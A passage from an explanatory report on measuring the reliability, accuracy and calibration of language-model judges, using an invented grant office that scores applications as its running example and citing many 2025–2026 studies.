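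Changing the scale had more effect on that separation. Moving from three points to five improved it, but moving to seven did not consistently improve it further. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found the best overall agreement between people and models on a scale from 0 to 5, although this varied by task. A coarser scale than 0 to 100 may therefore help, but other things matter too. Anand replaced a generic rubric scored from 0 to 5 with MT-Bench's own prompt, which includes reference answers and a scale from 1 to 10. The share of variance due to real differences between AI systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. A better design can raise the maximum achievable reliability, which repeating a poor design cannot do, however many times it is repeated.

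### The best of many prompts looks better than it is

Suppose the office writes 20 prompts, tests them on the same 200 labelled cases and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good and would each be right 80% of the time over a very large number of cases. On 200 cases, chance moves the measured accuracy by a typical amount of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

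The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore appear to be about 1.87 × 2.8 = 5.3 points better than it is, and the office will report an accuracy of about 85%. In practice, the prompts' errors are not independent, because a hard case is hard for all of them. If the correlation between their measured accuracies is *r*, the expected exaggeration is

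1.87 × 2.8 × √(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the exaggeration is 3.7 points, so the winner appears to be right about 84% of the time when its real accuracy is still 80%. With 2,000 cases instead of 200, the exaggeration would fall to about 1.2 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse when a program writes and tests the prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored better than the last. The final score was higher than the accuracy on fresh cases by 13 to 20 points with 16 test cases, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

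Prompt selection is still useful, because some prompts are better than others. When the starting instruction was a single sentence, the first rewrite often improved it, and on one classification task 75% to 100% of first rewrites did. The office can try any number of prompts on one set of labelled cases, provided that it reports the chosen prompt's accuracy on a separate set that it did not use to choose the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that separate sets are necessary even though the model learns nothing from the labels, because choosing a prompt on the same cases is enough to bias the accuracy estimate.

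A small second set removes the bias on average but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 64 fresh cases, Hu and Tang's estimates of the improvement were typically off by about 6 points. If the office then uses its second set to choose between prompts again, that set is no longer fresh.

### A complete rubric moves the judgment to its author

A vague rubric leaves decisions to the model. Suppose the grant rubric lists severe need and complete evidence as criteria but gives no weights for them. An applicant in severe need who has lost some documents gets the grant if need counts for 70% of the decision but not if it counts for 40%. Both weightings are compatible with the rubric, so better reasoning can't determine from the rubric which one is right. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges without reasoning settled such conflicts with majority rules that the rubric did not contain.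 Even a leading reasoning model did not state the assumptions behind its trade-offs.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that this gives the model authority over how to interpret the rules, while its verdict appears to follow directly from them.

The office could write a rubric that leaves nothing open, for example by defining severe need as owing at least two months' rent. Every prompt, model and run could then produce the same refusal for a family that owes seven weeks' rent and has an eviction notice. That consistency would come from someone's decision that seven weeks was not enough, and the office's tests would show no error even if that threshold was wrong. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports this argument, since it compared what makes judges strict and found that the content of the rubric mattered more than the choice of model.

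Moving the judgment to the author can still be an improvement. Applicants can read and challenge a written rule, and the people responsible for the scheme can change it, whereas nobody may notice a choice the model makes by itself. But the author needs the authority to set the rule, and the office has to check it against real cases.

A clearer rubric doesn't always bring the judge closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model found and rewrote unclear parts of a rubric without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Splitting a rubric into parts can also reduce agreement with people. When Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether answers followed instructions, Kendall's tau with human raters was 0.54 for a single overall score, 0.46 when the judge checked each requirement separately, and 0.17 when it checked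 them all in one response. The drop may be because counting the requirements met gives them all equal weight, which the human raters may not have done.

Models may apply even precise rules differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked their seven models to count words that conveyed specific information, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. The average correlation between the models was only 0.23, compared with 0.85 for how positive a text sounded. The low correlation may reflect problems with counting more than problems with rubrics, since the judges in Shergadwala's study also miscounted words.

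### An applicant three points above the threshold

An applicant's *settled* score is the average score they would get from the grant office over all acceptable prompts, models and runs. Suppose an applicant's settled score is 63, the threshold is 60, and single scores follow a bell curve around the settled score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold is then 3/5 = 0.6 standard deviations below the settled score, and the chance of a refusal is 27%.

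Running the judge many times would help the office only a little. An error of 5 points means a variance of 25. If a fifth of that variance comes from differences between runs, unlimited repetition removes 5 and leaves 20, which is an error of about 4.5 points. The chance of a refusal falls only to 25%. The next table assumes that differences between prompts cause 8 of the remaining 20 and differences between models cause the other 12. It ignores interactions between prompt and model.

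| Design | Error variance | Typical error | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 model, 1 run | 25 | 5.0 points | 27% |
| 1 prompt, 1 model, unlimited runs | 20 | 4.5 points | 25% |
| 4 prompts, 1 model, 1 run each | 15.3 | 3.9 points | 22% |
| 2 prompts, 2 models, 1 run each | 11.3 | 3.4 points | 19% |
| 4 prompts, 3 models, 1 run each | 6.4 | 2.5 points | 12% |

The 27% is a chance over all the prompts and models the office could have chosen, so rerunning the same judge won't reveal it. Suppose the office's prompt and model rate this applicant 6 points too low, at an average of 57. The score varies by only about 2.2 points between runs, so the judge refuses the application about 91% of the time. As with majority votes, more runs would only make this refusal more certain, even though most other acceptable set-ups would reverse it.

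If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have settled scores spread evenly between 55 and 65, a single score with an error of 5 points would give about 316 of them a different verdict from the one their settled score supports. Unlimited runs with the same prompt and model would reduce that number only to about 298.

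## Comparing verdicts with reference labels

An applicant's verdict could be wrong even if every prompt, model and run gave the same one. To measure how often verdicts are wrong, the grant office has to run the judge on cases that already have reference labels and count the errors. Any mistakes the panel made in those labels will distort the count.

### Counting each kind of error

Suppose the panel labels 1,000 randomly chosen applications and finds that 700 qualify. The invented results are as follows.

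| | Panel: qualifies | Panel: does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge grants | 625 | 75 | 700 |
| Judge refuses | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the panel on 850 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 85%. But it wrongly refuses 10.7% of the applicants who qualify (75 of 700) and wrongly pays 25% of those who don't (75 of 300). The office should report these rates separately, because a wrong refusal harms a household in need and a wrong grant costs the scheme money. One in four of the judge's refusals is wrong, a figure that may matter more to an applicant who has just been refused.

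Each rate also needs an interval, because a different sample of applications would give different counts. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The interval is 8.4% to 13.0% for wrong refusals, with *n* = 700, and 20.1% to 29.9% for wrong grants, with *n* = 300. Neither uses the full 1,000 as *n*. Over a full year with 7,000 qualifying applicants, the office should expect between 590 and 910 wrong refusals.

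The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the 1,800 verdicts wrong. The formula would give an interval of 3.7% to 5.7%, but the errors were concentrated in a few questions. An interval that allowed for this ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide. In the grant office, errors could cluster in a similar way among applications that the same charity helped to write.

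Almost all of Haiku's errors also went in one direction. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. An office that makes a separate error table for each criterion can find such lines and rewrite them.

The table also needs a row for cases without a verdict. The science test had 210 answers, but for 30 of them the software could not extract a complete set of verdicts from Haiku's output. With a pass mark of five points, Haiku made the correct pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the remaining 180. Over all 210 answers, its accuracy was 85.2% if a missing verdict counted as a fail and 79.5% if it counted as an error.

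### Easy cases can hide the hard ones

If 800 of the office's 1,000 test cases are clear and 200 are close to the threshold, the judge could reach 85% overall by being right on 744 of the clear cases (93%) and 106 of the close ones (53%), which would make its verdicts little better than chance for applicants near the threshold.

The office should therefore report the close cases separately, and the panel should mark them before anyone sees the judge's scores. If the office instead selected the cases that the judge scored between 50 and 70, it would leave out the applicants the judge was confidently wrong about.

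A judge can also do well overall but poorly on one type of case. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a judge on 485 pairs of answers, and it passed both of their overall checks. But under the stricter of two prompts, it chose the correct answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. Ties counted as failures, so the judge did not necessarily prefer the wrong answer in the other 96.

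Easy cases can greatly improve a judge's overall score without making it any better at hard ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions and picked the answer with the highest score, choosing at random when there was a tie. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. To see whether the scores led to good choices, Landesberg calculated

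recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random)

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answer, a random answer or the best answer. Recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when guessing would have done so about 25% of the time.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between questions. GPT-5's scores and the reference scores were both low for questions that every system answered poorly, but this does not help in choosing between four answers to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same question identical scores 67% of the time.

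Landesberg then added some deliberately unhelpful answers. The overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart.

The same thing could happen in a grant scheme with a fixed number of awards in each town. If some towns are much poorer than others, a judge could get a high correlation with the panel from addresses alone, without being able to tell which of two applicants from the same town is in greater need.

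This weakness is partly fixable. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, recovery on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. A newer model, GPT-5.2, reached 69% recovery with separate scores on a sample of 500 questions. Landesberg used the dataset's reference scores unchanged, so all these figures measure agreement with those scores, not necessarily with human judgment.

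### What 85% agreement means

A judge with 85% accuracy can be useful or nearly useless, depending on how common each verdict is. The next table shows three invented caseloads of 1,000 applications. In each, the judge agrees with the panel on 85% of cases and grants as many applications as the panel does.

| Share that each grants | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Non-qualifying applicants whom the judge refuses |
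|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 425 of 500 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.64 | 225 of 300 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.17 | 25 of 100 |

In the 70% caseload, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64. In the 90% caseload, chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. This low figure is fair because the judge fails to refuse three quarters of the applicants it should, as the last column shows, and the office would agree with the panel on 90% of cases instead of 85% if it granted every application.

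### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks, all of which ask the judge to compare two answers:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with human preferences as labels.
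- JudgeBench has 350 harder items, including mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is objectively correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labelled as better.

The table gives results for six of the judges. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between identical runs. Position bias is how far the first-shown answer's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Both come from MT-Bench.

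| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.841 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.606 | 0.88 | 0.932 | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.283 | 0.77 | 0.954 | 5.7 points |
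| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.578 | 0.82 | 0.988 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.289 | 0.62 | 0.992 | 19.2 points |

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute these gaps to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance can explain only a small part. They left ties out of raw agreement but apparently counted "tie" as a third verdict when calculating kappa. If the three verdicts are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. A kappa of 0.51 would mean agreement on only about 67% of cases. The judges therefore seem to have disagreed with people largely about which pairs were ties, and the raw figure leaves those pairs out. A grant office would make the same mistake if it reported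 accuracy only for the applications on which its panel had reached a decision.

Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Of the 21 judges, 11 moved by at least four places. Some of these changes mean little, because judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differed by less than one point of kappa on average. But on JudgeBench kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.875, so the choice of judge mattered far more there. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. An office that picked its judge from an MT-Bench ranking would have missed this improvement. Neither benchmark contains grant applications.

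Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best judges, agreed with 95.6% of the JudgeBench labels and changed only 2% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Several judges, including GPT-5.4, ran with their reasoning switched off or limited to keep the comparison even, so they may do better in normal use. Stronger models have come out since April 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it, but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Qwen's bias was 19.2 points, meaning it favoured one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, it changed 37% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar gap between stability and accuracy in two small, older models that scored 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score on all three runs for 97% and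 92% of the answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine human raters. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so human disagreement does not explain the models' low correlations.

Length had almost no overall effect in the 21-judge study. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was always below 0.011. This does not rule out the effect that Zhou and colleagues found when they lengthened the worse answer, because a correlation over ordinary pairs can be close to zero even if some verdicts depend on length.

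To validate a judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or a similar measure, swapping the order of answers, repeating each case at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. If repeatability is above 0.95, they would also check that position bias is below 10 points before calling the judge reliable.

### Why kappa depends on the caseload

Kappa corrects for how common each verdict is, so it can change even when the judge hasn't. A judge that correctly classifies 85% of the applicants who qualify and 85% of those who don't has an accuracy of 85% in any caseload, but its kappa is 0.70 if half of the applicants qualify, 0.66 if 70% do and 0.46 if 90% do. An office that saw the judge's kappa fall from 0.66 to 0.46 might think the judge had got worse, when only the mix of applicants had changed.

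In the extreme case, where every reference label is the same, kappa can't be used to tell accurate judges from inaccurate ones. One standard program for loading the RewardBench pairs always puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "A". If a judge says "A" for 90% of the pairs, its observed agreement is 90%, but its chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, which is also 90%. Kappa is therefore zero, as it is for any judge with accuracy below 100%. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, as RewardBench's own script does, they got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90 on the same benchmark.

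Kappa also does not weight wrong refusals and wrong grants by how much each matters to the office. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 applicants qualify. A judge whose only errors are 150 wrong refusals has a kappa of 0.69, while one whose only errors are 150 wrong grants has a kappa of 0.58. An office choosing by kappa alone would pick the first judge, which denies money to 150 households in need.

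These objections are a reason to publish the full error table alongside kappa. Readers can use the two error rates to calculate what kappa would be in a caseload with a different share of qualifying applicants, as long as the error rates stay the same. Raw agreement would not be a better headline figure, because it would be equal for those two judges and would give an advantage to a judge that granted everything in the 90% caseload.

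### Reliability coefficients that do not measure the judge

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use a statistic that doesn't need them. One candidate is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which test designers use to check whether the questions in a test go together, in the sense that people who get one right tend to get the others right. For a checklist of yes-or-no items it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

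where *K* is the number of items, *pⱼ* is the share of cases that meet item *j*, and *s²* is the variance of the total scores. A developer could compute this from a judge's verdicts and report the result as the judge's reliability.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that KR-20, a reliability coefficient, can fail to distinguish a judge that makes errors from a perfect one. The science answers in the study were built from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. Haiku's verdicts were wrong 4.7% of the time, yet their KR-20 was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts.

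The close match is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors were clustered, which raised it again. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. If all the applicants to a grant scheme were in similar circumstances, even a perfect judge would get a low KR-20.

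Two other statistics look more like accuracy because they use the pass mark. The dependability index compares how far the cases' underlying scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass-or-fail decision matches the one a much longer checklist of the same kind would give. The following results are for a pass mark of five points.

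| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Only the last row, which needs labels, ranks the correct verdicts above Haiku's. A single judge with a single prompt scored every case, so the other statistics cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers and between the checklist items. The study tested only one judge, on 13 questions, but this limitation comes from the design and would apply to any model.

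An office therefore needs either labels or varied wordings of the instruction to learn about its judge. Without either, it can use KR-20 only to learn about its checklist. An office with some labels can also compute any such coefficient on the labels themselves to find the value an error-free judge would have produced.

### Whether a model can replace a human rater

Human raters disagree with each other too, so an office may not want to demand perfect agreement from a judge. It could ask instead whether the judge agrees with the panel about as well as a member of the panel does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this question into a statistical test:

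1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 cases.
2. The office sets one person aside and checks, for each case, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. It calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
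4. The office repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is made because a model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. A judge therefore gets the most leeway when it replaces the most qualified people, which is hard to justify if its errors harm someone.

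With an allowance of 20 points, a judge that never refuses anyone can pass. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 test cases, granting 90 and refusing 10, and the judge grants all 100. Each expert matches the others on every case, and the judge does at least as well as each expert on 90% of cases. The gap of 10 points is significantly smaller than the allowance, so the judge wins against all three experts and passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for such unbalanced labels, and note that high-stakes uses may call for a stricter pass mark than winning against half of the raters.

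In the original experiments with six models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt.

A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), is harder for a poor judge to pass. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the judge's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.7, disagreement is 0.3, so alpha may fall by up to 0.03. In the invented example, the experts never disagree, so no added disagreement is allowed and the judge that grants everything fails. The new test also works when different people have labelled different cases.

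Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 71 passed with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including those on persuasiveness and hate speech.

One image dataset came with independent correct labels, so the test could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges when the human labellers are mostly right, as they were here 94% of the time.

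When the human raters are wrong, however, passing the test shows only that the judge resembles them. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge does best on their test by always giving the panel's majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong. Passing also means little when the raters barely agree. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass when the raters' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

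A judge can also pass the test overall but fail it for one group of raters. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups of raters, three of the four failed for Latinx raters.

The result also depends on how many judges someone tries. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria (87%), but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations tested passed. The 87% describes the best of many attempts, so the winner's curse applies here too, unless the office chooses its judge before the test or retests the winner on new cases.

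## Testing and correcting the scores as probabilities

Scores of 61 and 99 both lead to a grant, so a test that only compares verdicts with labels treats them alike. But the grant office also needs to know whether its scores are correct as probabilities, because the right threshold depends on whether they are.

### Why a threshold needs calibrated scores

Suppose the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful grant. If an applicant qualifies with probability *p*, refusing has an expected cost of 4 × p, and granting has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Refusing is better only if

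4p < 1 − p, or p < 0.20

The office should therefore refuse only when the probability of qualifying is below 20%. For other costs, the rule is

threshold = cost of a wrongful grant / (cost of a wrongful grant + cost of a wrongful refusal)

By this rule, the office's current threshold of 60 makes sense only if a wrongful grant is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a weighting the office may never have intended.

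The rule also fails if the scores are not calibrated. Suppose the judge gives 100 applicants a score of 10, but 30 of them qualify. Refusing them all costs 30 × 4 = 120, while granting them all costs 70 × 1 = 70. The office would make the worse choice and refuse them, because 10 is below the threshold of 20.

### Calibration tables, calibration error and the Brier score

To test calibration, the office groups labelled cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share who qualify. An invented judge gives these results on 1,000 applications:

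| Scores | Applications | Average score | Share who qualify | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 100 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 20–39 | 100 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 40–59 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60–79 | 200 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–100 | 500 | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with the score on one axis and the share who qualify on the other. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The overall average score here is 70% and 70% of the applicants qualify, so someone who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong.

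*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 points. This average obscures the 20-point gap in the lowest band, where the office refuses people. ECE also ignores discrimination, so it is zero for the judge that gives everyone 70.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

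Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The judge's score is written as a fraction, and the outcome is 1 for an applicant who qualifies and 0 for one who doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, and on average a judge gets its lowest by giving the true probability. If every applicant in the table has their band's average score, the Brier score is 0.167. The gaps contribute only 0.006, and the rest is there because every band contains both people who qualify and people who don't. The judge that gives everyone 70 has a Brier score of 0.21, which correctly ranks it as worse. But a single Brier score doesn't separate poor calibration from poor discrimination, so the office should report it with the table.

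The choice of bands can make the ECE too low or too high. Suppose that in the 60–79 band, half of the applicants score 62 and 80% of them qualify, while the other half score 78 and only 50% of them qualify. The gaps are 18 and 28 points in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel out, leaving the 5-point gap in the table. Splitting the band in two would raise the ECE from 6 to 9.6 points, although no score has changed. If a band is so narrow that it holds only ten cases, each with a true probability of 50%, the share who qualify will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would appear to have a large error.

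The office should therefore show how many cases are in each band and try several band widths. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, also use the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't require bands. They sort the cases by score, keep a weighted running total of the differences between outcomes and scores, and report the distance between the total's highest and lowest points.

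### Four sources of a probability

The office can get a probability from a judge in four ways.

| Source | What the office does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of "grant" from the model's output | Some vendors withhold them, and they mislead after written reasoning |
| Stated number | Asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | Models favour a few round, high numbers |
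| Agreement | Runs the judge ten times and counts the grants | It costs ten times as much, and a repeated mistake looks like certainty |
| Probe | Trains a small statistical model to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct | It needs labels and access to the inside of the model |

Most studies of these methods measure a model's confidence in its own answer, which for a refusal is 100 minus the grant office's score.

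*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of confidence for seven open-weight models that marked students' science answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.6 points for stated confidence, 22.9 for agreement among five runs and 23.5 for token probabilities. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the answers, which counts as 100% confidence, so average confidence by the agreement measure was about 97%. Only about 74% of the verdicts were right, and this gap explains almost all of the 22.9-point error.

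Stated confidence was not clearly better than token probabilities at identifying mistakes, though. With the larger models, token probabilities were slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on two of the three datasets. Neither measure separated them well, with average AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, got the opposite ranking for calibration. They showed six models a possible answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 11 points when they read the probability of the token "true" and 41 points when the model stated a percentage. The other five models showed the same pattern. One likely reason for the disagreement is that these models assessed all four options for each question, three of them wrong,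 while the graders assessed only their own verdicts. The best source depends on what the model is asked, so the office should compare sources using the question it will ask.

Probes can do much better than any of these, even on datasets they were not trained on, but can do worse on easy cases. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of answers from one dataset, PPE, and also tested it on two others. The table gives the ECE for judges based on Llama 70B.

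| Source | PPE (correctness) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 13.1 points | 14.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Agreement among ten runs | 20.2 points | 22.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Probe | 2.5 points | 7.7 points | 6.7 points |

RewardBench is easier, so the judge was usually right and its high confidence happened to match its accuracy. The probe gave more cautious estimates, which were too low for these easy cases. The probe needs only one run of the judge, but an office that rents a closed model can't use it.

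### Overconfidence in 2025 and 2026

Models are usually too confident, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on how hard the cases are. In a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79% (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). The models were overconfident on hard logic questions, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

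To isolate the effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables provide the true probabilities. The models' stated probabilities rose as the allowed error grew, but by less than the true probabilities did. When the guess had to be within one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the stated average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

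Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 3.7 points on this task, compared with 15.0 for six chat models. The chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. An office with a threshold of 60 would therefore have many applicants at exactly 60, and their outcomes would depend on whether the rule was "60 or above" or "above 60".

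Newer models vary widely. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required local knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Model or person | Brier score |
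|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals Claude's to three decimals, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. The volunteer's result is stronger evidence. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, but had almost the same Brier score, so the volunteer's confidence must have been more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so an office shouldn't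 simply lower every model's confidence.

Combining several judges does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a statistical model that combined judges' votes assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers on 87% of the JudgeBench items, but only 77.7% of those answers were correct.

Offices have to measure calibration themselves, because developers rarely report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

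### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This training penalizes wrong probabilities, so base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its effect on calibration by reading the token probabilities for the options in exam questions. The table compares three base models with their post-trained versions in the usual chat format.

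| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Across the six models in the study, ECE rose by an average of 15.8 points. Post-training itself accounted for 13.1 of these points and the chat format for 2.7.

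The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the average difference was 18 points. An office can therefore open a new conversation, present the verdict as a user's suggestion and ask for the probability that it is correct. This reduced overconfidence in the experiments but did not remove it.

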